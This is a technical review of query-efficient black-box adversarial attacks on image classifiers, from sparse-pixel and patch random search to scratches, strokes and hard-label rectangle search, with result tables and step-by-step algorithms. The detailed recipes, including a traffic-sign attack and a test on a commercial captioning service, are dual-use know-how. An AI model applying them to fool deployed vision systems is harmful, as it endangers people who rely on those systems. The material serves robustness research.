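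Croce and colleagues also report robust error, the share of all images that the network gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong beforehand. With 50 pixels, this was 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50. The best white-box attack they tested under the same limit, PGD0 from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), reached 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it had full access to the gradients and the random search used only confidence scores.

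Part of the explanation is that the search does not have to find the best pixels, only good enough ones. Croce and colleagues analyse a simplified linear classifier with n input values, each 0 or 1, where the attacker may change k of them and any k from the best m will do. The search swaps one value per query. If i of its current choices are already among the best m, the next swap adds another with probability

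`((k - i) / k) × ((m - i) / (n - k))`

The chance that a swap helps is the chance of dropping a poor choice times the chance of picking up a good one. Both depend on i, the number of good values already held, and adding up the inverses of their product for i from 0 to k - 1 gives the expected number of queries. A 224 x 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, so testing each one separately takes about 150,000 queries. With k = 150, random search takes about 91,000 queries to find 150 values from the best 1%, but only about 8,400 to find 150 from the best 10%.

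Good choices also take many more queries to find near the end of the search. In the 10% case, the first takes about 10 queries and the last about 1,500. An attack that can stop as soon as the label changes often avoids those later queries. The formula does not predict the counts in the table, because real networks aren't linear and the search starts with larger swaps.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

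On VGG with 150 pixels, the mean was 171 queries and the median was 25. Half of the images needed 25 queries or fewer, so the other half must have needed at least 2 × 171 − 25 = 317 on average.

This gap probably arises because images differ greatly in difficulty. The attack succeeds almost at once on many of them, and a minority account for most of the queries. Chance alone would not produce such a gap. If all images were equally difficult, the 1/p model would put the median at about 118 queries. A search that builds on its progress should also become more likely to succeed over time, which would bring the median even closer to the mean.

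Some of the spread could come from runs that got stuck through bad luck rather than because the image was hard. Repeating the search many times on each image would separate bad luck from difficulty. Croce and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with ten random seeds, and the overall figures hardly changed (a mean of 193 ± 16 queries and a median of 26 ± 2). The gap between mean and median is therefore not an accident of one run, but these averages do not show how much the query count for a single image varies between runs.

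Failures widen the gap further because each one is counted as using the full query budget. In the repeated runs with 50 pixels on VGG, successful attacks averaged 497 queries, while all attacks averaged 745. The 2.6% of attacks that failed added about 260 queries to the overall average.

The median query count is the better guide for an attacker who can choose among many images or give up on one that takes too many queries. An attacker who must change the label of one particular image may need far more queries than the median, because the distribution has a long tail.

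### Patch-RS: move the square or repaint it

Patch-RS is the version of Sparse-RS that fits a single square patch to one image, though with some changes it also produces universal patches. The search starts with a black square and paints 1,000 smaller squares of random sizes and random extreme colours onto it. Each later query tests either a new position or new content, but not both. In untargeted attacks, one query in five moves the patch and the other four repaint part of it. In targeted attacks, which have larger patches and query budgets, one query in ten moves the patch.

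A move shifts the patch by a random distance in each direction without changing its content, and the original pixels reappear where it used to be. On a 224 x 224 image, the largest allowed shift starts at 168 pixels and falls steadily to zero by the end of the search.

A repaint fills a random smaller square inside the patch with one colour. In a 20 x 20 patch, this inner square is about 13 pixels wide at first, about 9 after 10 queries and about 3 after 500. Eventually it shrinks to one pixel, and in the second half of this single-pixel phase each repaint changes only one colour channel.

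The schedule scales with the query budget. With 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, the changes get smaller ten times as fast. The first 500 queries of a long run therefore differ from a run planned for 500 queries, which might do better or worse.

Croce and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images, with a budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones, whose target classes were chosen at random. The last column gives the success rate of LOAP, a white-box attack that updates the patch's content by following the gradient and its position by trying small shifts.

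| Patch | Goal | Network | Patch-RS success | Mean queries | Median queries | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 x 20 (0.8%) | untargeted | VGG | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 98.3% |
| 20 x 20 (0.8%) | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 | 82.2% |
| 40 x 40 (3.2%) | targeted | VGG | 72.7% | 22,912 | 14,407 | 99.4% |
| 40 x 40 (3.2%) | targeted | ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 30,290 | 34,775 | 94.8% |

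In untargeted attacks, a patch covering less than 1% of the image changed the label within about 440 queries for half of the images. Targeted attacks needed far more queries, with a median over 30 times higher on VGG, even though the patch had four times the area.

The white-box column helps show whether Patch-RS failed because an image had few or no working patches or because the search needed more queries. On ResNet-50, full access to the gradients raised the untargeted success rate by less than 3 percentage points, so most of Patch-RS's failures there were probably on images where a working 20 x 20 patch is rare or does not exist. In targeted attacks on the same network, the white-box attack succeeded on 94.8% of images and Patch-RS on 55.6%. Working patches therefore existed for most of the images on which Patch-RS failed, but it did not find them within 50,000 queries.

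In that last row the median is above the mean, the reverse of the usual pattern. Over 44% of the attacks failed, and each failed attack counts as exactly 50,000 queries, however many more it would have needed. When so many attacks hit the limit, the gap between mean and median no longer shows how much the images differ.

Croce and colleagues also ran two other score-based attacks with the same 20 x 20 patch. A version of LOAP that estimates gradients from scores succeeded on 55.1% of images for VGG and 40.6% for ResNet-50. Each step uses 11 queries, ten to estimate the gradient and one to test a possible move, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows only about 900 steps. TPA succeeded on 46.1% of images for VGG and 49.0% for ResNet-50. It did much better in Yang and colleagues' tests, but there it could add several patches, while here it could only fill one small square with texture. Researchers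 still used Patch-RS as a baseline in 2026, for example in *STROKE*.

The ratio of moves to repaints also affects the success rate and the number of queries. On VGG, equal numbers of moves and repaints gave a success rate of 86.8% and a median of 352 queries. One move for every four repaints, the ratio Patch-RS uses, raised the success rate to 87.8% but increased the median to 429. With nine moves for every repaint, the success rate fell to 76.8% and the median rose to 779. It seems that a good position is enough for many easy images, while harder ones need more repainting.

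### Why a pixel limit misleads gradient methods

White-box attacks beat Patch-RS on patches, but the white-box attack PGD0 lost to Sparse-RS on scattered pixels. The results differ because patch attacks and scattered-pixel attacks have to respect different limits.

With a fixed square mask, every pixel value inside the square can vary continuously between 0 and 1. The average of two allowed patches is also allowed, so a gradient method can move gradually from one to the other. Only the square's position is discrete, and one square has few possible positions. A limit on the number of changed pixels instead makes the set of allowed attacks non-convex, which means that the average of two allowed attacks may not be allowed. If the limit is 50 and two attacks change 50 pixels each with no overlap, their average changes 100.

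PGD0 limits the number of changed pixels to k by taking a gradient step and then undoing all but the k largest changes. Suppose an attack may change two pixels and has already changed A and B substantially. The next gradient step changes a third pixel, C, by 0.05, but the attack resets C to its original value because the changes to A and B are larger. This happens again on each following step, so C never builds up a large enough change to replace A or B, even if changing it at full strength would be the best choice. Random search avoids this problem because it gives C an extreme colour straight away and checks the result.

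Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, address the problem by giving each pixel a separate importance score. Gradient steps change these scores gradually, and the attack modifies only the pixels with the highest ones. If the chosen set stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. A change of size d counts as

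`d² / (d² + σ)`

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack can then use gradients to reduce the count, and it resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs.

These methods have largely removed random search's advantage on ordinary networks. Cinà and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 with a limit of 100 changed colour values, and report a success rate of 99.7% for σ-zero and 89.3% for Sparse-RS. They gave Sparse-RS only 2,000 queries, and more might have narrowed the gap. Zhong and Liu ran random search and their own gradient attack for up to 10,000 steps on a network that classifies German traffic signs, with 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. The network's accuracy fell to 18.0% under random search and 0.3% under the gradient attack.

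Random search still beat gradient attacks on some networks trained to resist attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu had trained against attacks that change few pixels kept 81.7% accuracy under their best gradient attack and 61.8% under Sparse-RS. Gradients can therefore mislead an attack, and a test that uses only gradient attacks may make a network look safer than it is. The 2022 result is better evidence that white-box attacks were weak at the time than that random search is generally superior.

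### Does keeping the pixels together cost queries?

In Croce and colleagues' tests, attacks that changed scattered pixels needed fewer queries than patch attacks, even though they changed far fewer pixels. On VGG, the median was 88 queries for 50 scattered pixels and 429 for a 20 x 20 patch (400 pixels). On ResNet-50, the medians were 150 and 438.

In principle, scattered pixels can do at least as well as a patch of the same area, because an attacker who may choose any 400 pixels may choose 400 that form a square. Measuring how much the patch restriction weakens an attack in practice requires masks with similar numbers of pixels. Zhong and Liu tested several such masks on ordinary networks, using an extended version of Sparse-RS and their own gradient attack. The figures show the networks' accuracy under each attack. Before the attacks, accuracy was 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on ImageNet-100,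 a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Mask | Pixels | After random search | After gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | scattered pixels | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | two 3 x 3 squares | 18 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | one 5 x 5 square | 25 | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | one full row | 32 | 22.5% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | scattered pixels | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | two 10 x 10 squares | 200 | 13.0% | 4.6% |
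| ImageNet-100 | one full row | 224 | 54.8% | 5.2% |

Keeping the pixels together made both attacks less successful, but it hurt random search much more. With a full row on ImageNet-100, the gradient attack left only 5.2% accuracy, so working rows existed for nearly all images, but random search failed to find them for more than half. In this test, contiguity therefore hurt random search mostly by making working masks harder to find, which means more queries for an attacker. Only a small part of the drop in success came from a lack of working masks.

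One likely reason is that scattered pixels are easier to improve a few at a time. The search can replace two bad pixels and keep the other 148. When it moves a square, all the pixels move together, and colours that worked in the old place may not work in the new one. As the colours become better suited to the square's position, fewer moves lower the loss.

Scattered pixels also affect more of the network. Each pixel lies inside nine 3 x 3 filter windows, so 50 isolated pixels affect up to 450 windows, while a 7 x 7 square, with 49 pixels, affects only 81. Squares did better than scattered changes in Square Attack, but that attack limited how strong each change could be, and a faint change has to fill a window to have much effect on it. A pixel that may take any colour can have a strong effect on its own.

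Position matters as well as shape. Croce and colleagues tested a fixed frame of 1,776 pixels, two pixels wide, around the edge of the image. Their search succeeded on 90.2% of images for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet-50, more than with the 20 x 20 patch. The median query counts were also higher, at 763 and 588. For the easier half of the images, the search needed fewer queries with the small patch, which it could move to a weak spot, than with the fixed frame, which has more than four times as many pixels.

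## Do thin strokes or several small patches need fewer queries than one square?

Thin lines, round spots and groups of small squares are among the many possible masks between one solid square and 400 scattered pixels. Three research groups have found that attacks with several separate pieces succeed more often than Patch-RS, the random search for a single square, and need fewer queries. The size of the reduction depends on the network. Thin strokes needed about an eighth of the queries that a square did on DenseNet-121, but about half on ResNet-50.

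Changing the mask changes which altered images are possible, how many of them fool the classifier, and how many numbers it takes to describe each one. A 20 x 20 patch takes 1,202 numbers (two for position and 1,200 for colour values), while a bar of fixed size in a single colour takes six. Searching only these bars excludes almost every possible patch, so it saves queries only if a larger share of the remaining candidates fool the classifier.

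### Scratches

In 2023, Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, in *Adversarial Scratches*, attacked images with curves one pixel wide. Each scratch is a Bézier curve, a standard way to draw smooth lines in computer graphics:

`B(t) = (1 - t)² P0 + 2(1 - t)t P1 + t² P2`

The curve runs from P0 to P2 as t goes from 0 to 1, and bends toward P1. The three points take six numbers and the colour takes three, so nine numbers describe a scratch of any length. The colour is one of the eight extreme colours that Patch-RS uses.

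An optimiser proposes the numbers, and the attack cuts each curve to the permitted length, draws it and submits the image. The optimiser then receives the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and uses it to make the next proposal. Here are the results on ResNet-50 with about 400 pixels and 10,000 queries:

| Mask | Numbers to choose | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
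| one 20 x 20 square (Patch-RS) | 1,202 | 79.5% | 438 |
| three scratches of up to 133 pixels | 27 | 97.9% | 27 |
| any 400 pixels (Sparse-RS) | 2,000 | 99.9% | 25 |

The Patch-RS row comes from Croce and colleagues' own tests, in which they counted each failure as 10,000 queries, while the scratch figures cover only successes. Few scratch attacks failed, so this difference barely affects the median, but it does affect the mean. Giulivi and colleagues report a mean of 302 queries for scratches, against 2,808 for Patch-RS. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the scratch mean to about 506.

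The success rate of scratches is more surprising than their query count. In Croce and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, a white-box attack with a 20 x 20 square succeeded on only 82.2% of images, and scratches beat that without access to gradients. Many images that seem to have no working square of this size therefore do have working scratches, so scratches do more than make the search easier.

Scratches lose this advantage when they are very short. With a single scratch of 50 pixels, the success rate fell to 55.8%, compared with 83.9% for 50 scattered pixels in the same tests. (Croce and colleagues had reported 94.6% for scattered pixels.)

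Giulivi and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 trained on 58 classes of traffic sign, allowing changes only on the sign. Three scratches succeeded on every image with a median of 6 queries, while a version of Patch-RS with the same restriction succeeded on 97.5% of images with a median of 195. They then tried one photograph of a plane on Microsoft's commercial captioning service. The sixth query changed the caption from a plane to "a green and white rocket", and the twenty-fifth changed it to a wind turbine. One image is too few to tell how often this works, but the test shows that the method can run against a real service.

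### A square made of circles

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) keeps the square but builds its content from 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles on a black background. The patch measures 40 x 40 pixels, 3.2% of the image. Seven numbers define each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for colour and one for transparency. With two more for the patch's position, the search has to choose 702 numbers, instead of the 4,802 needed to set each pixel's colour separately.

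In four of every five queries, the search changes the circles slightly at random. In the fifth, it tries a new position for the patch, and early on it sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck. Once the patch fools the classifier, the search accepts only patches that still fool it and look more like the part of the image they cover. It therefore uses all 10,000 queries on every image, so its results don't show how few would be enough.

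Comparing CamoPatch with Patch-RS gives some evidence on whether a shorter description of the patch helps when the mask stays the same. CamoPatch, which uses the shorter description, left ResNet-50 with 10.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 8.0%, compared with 15.9% and 19.0% for Patch-RS. On VGG-16, Patch-RS did slightly better, with 6.8% against 9.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A shorter description seems to help on some networks, although the two attacks also use different search rules.

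### IMPACT

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, search for the shape, position, number and content of the patches together. They argue that earlier attacks were less effective because they simplified the problem by handling these choices separately. The choices depend on one another. For example, a second patch may be useful only because of what the first one does.

Searching for the mask and its content together could involve a huge number of variables, so IMPACT uses a compressed code for both. It first applies differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack, to the mask and content together. It then refines only the content with an evolutionary strategy.

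A separate step merges neighbouring regions into connected patches with irregular outlines. Yang, Zuo and colleagues added it so the patches could be applied to physical objects, where a few solid pieces are easier to place than many scattered ones. A digital attacker doesn't need this step, since editing 20 separate parts of an image file is as easy as editing one.

In published tests on ResNet-50, with 2% of the image area and a limit of 10,000 queries, IMPACT succeeded 96.4% of the time and used 1,044 queries on average, while Patch-RS succeeded 93.6% of the time and used 1,408. IMPACT used about a quarter fewer queries, a modest reduction for a much more flexible attack. The reduction is also hard to attribute to joint optimisation in particular, because the two attacks use different masks, code and search methods.

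### STROKE, step by step

STROKE, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, uses simpler pieces and a simpler search. A stroke is a filled, rotated rectangle of a single colour. In the main untargeted tests it is 24 pixels long, and either one pixel wide (for a nominal 1% of the image) or two (for 2%). The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a stroke with a random position, angle and colour on the current image, submit the result and record the confidence in the original class.
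2. Do this for 25 different strokes, each on its own copy of the current image.
3. Keep the stroke that gives the lowest confidence, and repeat from step 1 to add another.
4. When the strokes reach the area limit, stop adding. Remove one stroke and redraw the others on the clean image.
5. Try 25 random replacements for the missing stroke. Accept one only if it lowers the confidence further than the old stroke did, and otherwise put the old one back.
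6. Move on to the next stroke and repeat steps 4 and 5, going round the list as often as necessary.

An untargeted attack ends as soon as the top label changes or the budget runs out. In the adding phase, the attack keeps the best of the 25 strokes even if all of them make the image worse for the attack, whereas the replacement phase never accepts a worse image.

Two per cent of a 224 x 224 image is about 1,003 pixels, enough for about 21 non-overlapping strokes of 24 x 2 pixels. At 25 queries per stroke, adding them all takes about 525 queries. The attack averaged 176 queries on VGG-16, enough to add about seven strokes, which cover at most 336 pixels, or 0.7% of the image. Most attacks on this network therefore succeed before any replacement begins.

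Choosing the best of 25 strokes in each round balances the number of queries against the area covered. Suppose 5% of strokes are good. The chance that a round contains at least one of them is 1 - 0.95^10 = 40% with 10 candidates, 72% with 25 and 92% with 50. Small rounds use up the area limit on poor strokes, while large rounds use extra queries for small improvements. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern on ResNet-50: rounds of 10 succeeded 95.4% of the time with an average of 913 queries, rounds of 25 succeeded 98.4% of the time with 796, and rounds of 50 succeeded 99.8% of the time with 948.

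### Query counts and run times

The table compares untargeted attacks on ImageNet, each limited to 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries, counting each failure as 10,000. Gupta and colleagues took the figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS from the IMPACT paper.

| Network | Nominal area | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 92.8%, 1,469 | 90.0%, 1,518 | 88.2%, 1,990 |
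| ResNet-50 | 2% | 98.4%, 796 | 96.4%, 1,044 | 93.6%, 1,408 |
| VGG-16 | 1% | 100%, 231 | 94.6%, 1,310 | 92.4%, 1,562 |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 100%, 176 | 95.2%, 1,069 | 94.4%, 1,191 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 95.8%, 1,106 | 88.4%, 1,652 | 86.2%, 2,175 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 95.2%, 1,131 | 95.0%, 1,157 | 91.8%, 1,524 |

STROKE did far better than the other two on VGG-16, but at 2% of the image area it was almost level with IMPACT on ViT-B/16. Figures copied from other papers are a weak basis for comparison because test images and software differ. When Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS on ViT-B/16 themselves, it averaged 2,915 queries instead of 1,524.

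STROKE also did better in their own runs of Patch-RS on two more networks. On DeiT-B, Patch-RS succeeded on 95.6% of images with an average of 3,607 queries, and STROKE succeeded on 99.8% with an average of 592. On DenseNet-121, Patch-RS succeeded on 96.5% with an average of 1,387 queries, and STROKE succeeded on 100% with an average of 180.

Gupta and colleagues ran all three attacks on ResNet-50 with the same images, hardware and way of counting queries:

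| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE averages only 5% fewer queries than IMPACT here, entirely because it fails less often. IMPACT failed on 4.2% of images, which adds 420 queries to its average, while STROKE's failures add 160. Counting only successes, IMPACT averages about 437 queries and STROKE about 646. This comparison slightly favors IMPACT, since STROKE's successes probably include some harder images, but IMPACT may well need fewer queries on easy images. Patch-RS averages about 860 queries on its successes, so both attacks with several pieces also need fewer queries than the square when they succeed.

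IMPACT takes about 100 times as long to run as STROKE even though they use similar numbers of queries, so most of IMPACT's time goes on its own computation. A researcher testing 500 images would need less than two minutes with STROKE and more than three hours with IMPACT. The difference matters less to someone attacking a remote service that takes a tenth of a second to answer, because 800 queries sent one after another take 80 seconds anyway.

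STROKE has another advantage in that situation because the 25 candidates in a round do not depend on each other. An attacker can send them all at once and wait about 32 times instead of 796, whereas Patch-RS needs each answer before it can choose the next image.

On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, with 5% of the area and a budget of 5,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on every image and averaged 56 queries. IMPACT averaged 114 and Patch-RS 157, and both succeeded on more than 97% of images. Five per cent of a 32 x 32 image is only 51 pixels, but a larger share of the image than in the ImageNet tests.

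Solid patches may still be better for physical attacks. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed altered images with a phone from 20 cm away. Strokes succeeded on 99% of the digital files and 46% of the photographs, while IMPACT's patches succeeded on 85% of the files and 52% of the photographs.

### Is a smaller search the reason?

Giulivi and colleagues attribute their success to the search having far fewer values to choose. Their results only partly support this explanation. Scattered pixels need 2,000 values and scratches need 27, but scattered pixels succeeded slightly more often and had almost the same median number of queries.

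They also varied the number of scratches while keeping the limit at about 400 pixels. One scratch succeeded on 89.6% of images with a median of 54 queries. Three scratches succeeded on 97.9% with a median of 27, and five succeeded on the same percentage with a median of 23. The search with five scratches was faster than the search with one, even though five take 45 numbers to describe and one takes nine. Part of the reason is that long scratches rarely reach their full length, so a single scratch covered only 187 pixels on average, while five covered 373 in total.

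Colour gives a clearer test. Making every stroke white reduces the numbers to search for each stroke from six to three. On ResNet-50, this lowered the success rate from 98.4% to 95.2% and raised the number of queries from 796 to 1,125. ViT-B/16 showed the same pattern. Removing a choice helps only when the remaining candidates are at least as good, and white is often the wrong colour.

By contrast, when Giulivi and colleagues let the search choose one colour for all three scratches, the success rate hardly changed and the average number of queries fell from 302 to 252. The search had six fewer values to choose but kept almost all of its useful candidates. The number of queries depends on the share of candidates that work, as in the 1/p model, and the number of values is only a rough guide to that share.

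### Does the shape of each piece matter?

The exact outline seems to matter little. Straight scratches succeeded on 96.3% of images and curved ones on up to 97.9%, with similar query counts. Gupta and colleagues replaced their strokes with other shapes of about 36 pixels each and kept the rest of the attack the same, with a nominal 2% of the area:

| Shape of each piece | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
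| 18 x 2 rectangle | 99.4%, 799 | 96.8%, 1,067 |
| 13.6 x 3.4 ellipse | 95.2%, 795 | 97.6%, 756 |
| 9.6 x 4.8 ellipse | 95.6%, 890 | 97.4%, 717 |
| circle, 6.8 across | 96.8%, 742 | 96.6%, 744 |
| 6 x 6 square | 93.0%, 1,485 | 96.0%, 1,151 |

On ResNet-50, circles 6.8 pixels across needed half as many queries as 6 x 6 squares, though they are just as short and thick and cover nearly the same number of pixels. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' explanation that squares did poorly because short, thick pieces make the search less effective. Failures account for about 380 of the 743 extra queries that squares needed, and the rest have no obvious cause. Until someone explains that gap, the table is poor evidence that thin shapes in particular need fewer queries.

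A single thin line seems to be a poor mask, although strokes do well when there are many of them. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, changed only 4, 9 or 16 pixels, arranged as a square, row, column or diagonal, or scattered freely. They attacked two ordinary classifiers and four models that match images to text descriptions, using differential evolution with up to 30,000 queries. Among the connected shapes, the square generally did best. Zhong and Liu's random search also did much worse with a full row of pixels than with two small squares.

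### Does it help to spread the pieces out?

Scattered pixels were the best arrangement on most of the models Botocan and colleagues tested, including ResNet-50. On CLIP, which uses a vision transformer, targeted attacks succeeded on 68% of images with 16 scattered pixels and about 50% with a 4 x 4 square. The scattered attack had to choose 80 numbers and the square attack 50, so a smaller search cannot explain the scattered attack's higher success rate.

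Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels do well because they alter more of a transformer's tiles. Strokes also spread across many tiles. A 24-pixel line at a random position and angle crosses about three 16 x 16 tiles on average, so 21 strokes can touch up to about 60 of the 196 tiles. A single 32 x 32 square covers the same area, 2% of the image, but touches at most nine tiles.

One detail of the STROKE results fits this account. The nominal 1% and 2% limits allow roughly the same number of strokes, because the strokes are twice as wide at 2%. On ViT-B/16, doubling the width barely changed the success rate (95.8% at 1%, 95.2% at 2%) or the number of queries (1,106 and 1,131). On ResNet-50, which does not use tiles, it raised the success rate from 92.8% to 98.4% and nearly halved the number of queries.

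Spreading out the changed pixels does not work best against every convolutional network. ALIGN, an image-and-text model with a convolutional image encoder, was most vulnerable to the square. Altering 16 pixels in a 4 x 4 block changed its answer on 99% of images. In targeted attacks, the success rate rose much more from 2 x 2 to 3 x 3 blocks than from 3 x 3 to 4 x 4. Botocan and colleagues link this to the network's 3 x 3 filters, which a 3 x 3 block fills completely.

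Spreading may also help the search find weak spots. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, mapped the effect of patch position with more than 150 million evaluations on ImageNet images. They found systematic hot-spots where patches covering as little as 2% of the image caused confident errors. Placing patches using automatic outlines of the objects raised success rates by 8 to 13 percentage points across five networks.

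Suppose such spots make up 10% of an image. A randomly placed square has a 10% chance of landing on one, but the chance that at least one of 20 random strokes does is 1 - 0.9^20 = 88%. A single stroke has less effect than a large square, but the attacker can keep one that lands on such a spot and look for the next.

A direct test of spreading would use the same search for one large square and for many small ones of the same total area. The closest available comparison, on ResNet-50, shows little benefit from spreading. STROKE with 6 x 6 squares succeeded on 93.0% of images with 1,485 queries, while Patch-RS with one large square succeeded on 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE needed 742 queries when it used circles instead. Spreading probably helps on transformers, but its effect on convolutional networks is less certain.

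### How much comes from the search rule?

Giulivi and colleagues tested several optimisers on the same three scratches. Their version of Croce and colleagues' random search succeeded on 83.6% of images, differential evolution on 93.9%, and their preferred evolutionary method on 97.9%. Random search with a square had succeeded on 79.5%, so replacing the square with scratches raised the success rate by only about four points. Switching from random search to the preferred evolutionary method added another 14.

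Replacing strokes also helps most when the area limit is tight. With 18 x 2 strokes on ResNet-50 and a limit of 1% of the area, adding strokes alone succeeded on 64.0% of images, and adding followed by replacement succeeded on 84.6%, a gain of 20.6 points. At 2%, the gain was only 3.8 points, from 95.6% to 99.4%. The attack chooses its first strokes before the later ones, so some can turn out to be useless, and this does more harm at the 1% limit, where only about 14 strokes fit.

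Replacement is probably worth less than 20.6 points, because the version without it stopped when it reached the area limit and left most of its 10,000 queries unused. A fairer comparison would let that version clear the image and start again with new random strokes until it ran out of queries. If a single attempt on an image has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time.

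## How can an attack work when the model returns only a label?

Most small edits leave the top label unchanged, whether they help the attack or not, so a hard-label attacker can't tell which edit to try next. Patch-RS keeps a change only if the loss falls, but a loss computed from the label alone stays the same until the label changes. Until that happens, Patch-RS undoes every change and so only tests single edits to its first random patch. This is little better than the random trials of the 1/p model, and p is usually tiny for a chosen target class.

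### Working backwards from the target class

The attacker usually reverses the search, starting with an image that the model already assigns to the target class, such as a photograph of a banana, and turning it bit by bit into the victim image. After each change, the attacker queries the model, keeps the change if the label is still "banana", and undoes it otherwise.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x' that solves

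`minimise D(x, x') subject to f(x') = t`

where x is the victim image, f(x') is the top label of x' and t is the target class. D measures how much of the victim image is still missing, for example the number of changed pixels or the area of a patch. The attacker can calculate D without a query, so it can guide the search in place of the confidence score. The model only has to confirm that x' still has the right label.

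Queries near the point where the label changes are also more informative. Suppose an attacker blends a photograph of a banana with one of a stop sign. The model labels an even blend "banana" and a blend with 75% stop sign "stop", so the label changes somewhere in between, and the attacker tests 62.5% next. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries in total locate the change to within 0.1 percentage points. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both replies are equally likely, but only about 0.01 bits when one of them has a 99.9% chance. Queries that make small edits to the victim image are close to the second case, because such edits rarely change the label.

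The first image already has the target label, so the attack has technically succeeded before the search begins. A 100% success rate therefore means little without a limit on how much of the victim image may change.

The idea comes from attacks that spread faint changes over the whole image. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the border between the two labels while moving closer to the victim image. It adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wanted label. On ResNet-50, it needed about 1.2 million queries on average to converge, although the changes became almost invisible much earlier. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made better use of the rejected steps. To approximate the gradient's direction, it tries a hundred or more tiny random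 steps from a point on the border, adds up the directions that kept the label, and subtracts those that lost it. In targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, the median distance from the victim image after 20,000 queries was 10.95, compared with 40.92 for the Boundary Attack.

### A pasted piece as the starting point

A whole photograph of the target class differs from the victim image almost everywhere, so an attack that starts from one has a large distance to close. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, started instead from the victim image with a small piece of a target-class photograph pasted onto it. They used a second network to find the regions that mattered most for the target class, such as an animal's eyes and nose, and cut those out. For each victim image they made 50 candidates with the pieces at random sizes and positions, sorted them by distance from the victim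 image, and queried the model until it gave one the target label. Usually one of the first ten worked.

An improved version of the Boundary Attack then refined the image. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, and an attack succeeded once the total change fell below a fixed limit. The attack needed a median of 5,485 queries when it started from the closest photograph of the target class, and 1,541 (72% fewer) when it started from the pasted image. Adjusting the attack's settings to suit the pasted image reduced the median to 1,028, 81% fewer than with the photograph. With a limit of 500 queries, the success rate rose from 4% to 32%.

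Diehl and colleagues wanted a change too faint to see, so they used most of their queries to make the pasted piece fade. A patch attacker can skip that stage because the victim image with the pasted piece is already a working patch attack. Finding it takes about ten queries, before any attempt to make the piece as small as possible.

### DevoPatch: a patch described by four numbers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, built an attack around that missing step. DevoPatch takes one photograph that the model assigns to the target class and copies a rectangle of it onto the same position in the victim image. It then searches for the smallest rectangle that still produces the target label. (GRAPHITE, a hard-label attack on traffic signs, also starts from target-class content and shrinks the area it covers.)

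The search has to choose only four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners of a rectangle, because all the colours come from the photograph. A 224 x 224 image has about 624 million such rectangles, far fewer than the number of ways to colour even a 20 x 20 patch.

The search uses differential evolution, like the one-pixel attack, and keeps a group of ten rectangles. The first ten are large. Each has its top left corner within the first 35% of the rows and columns and its bottom right corner within the last 35%, and each must produce the target label. If ten or so attempts at a starting rectangle fail, DevoPatch switches to rectangles that cover almost the whole image. Every later round creates one new rectangle and uses one query:

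1. Mutation: take the smallest rectangle in the group and add the difference between two others chosen at random.
2. Crossover: add -1, 0 or 1 at random to each of the four numbers.
3. Selection: submit the image with the new rectangle. If it has the target label and the rectangle is smaller than the largest one in the group, the new rectangle replaces the largest. Otherwise, discard it.

Here is one round on a 20 x 20 image with a group of only four rectangles, all of which produce the target label:

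| Rectangle | Top | Left | Bottom | Right | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 12 x 12 = 144 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 13 x 15 = 195 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 16 x 15 = 240 |
| D (largest) | 2 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 17 x 18 = 306 |

Suppose the search picks B and C for the mutation. B minus C is (2, -1, -1, -1), and adding this to A gives (6, 2, 15, 14). The crossover step then adds (0, 1, 1, -1), which gives (6, 3, 16, 13), a rectangle of 10 x 10 = 100 pixels. The attacker pastes this part of the photograph onto the victim image and submits it, which uses one query. If the model returns the target class, the new rectangle replaces D and becomes the smallest in the group. If not, the group stays the same.

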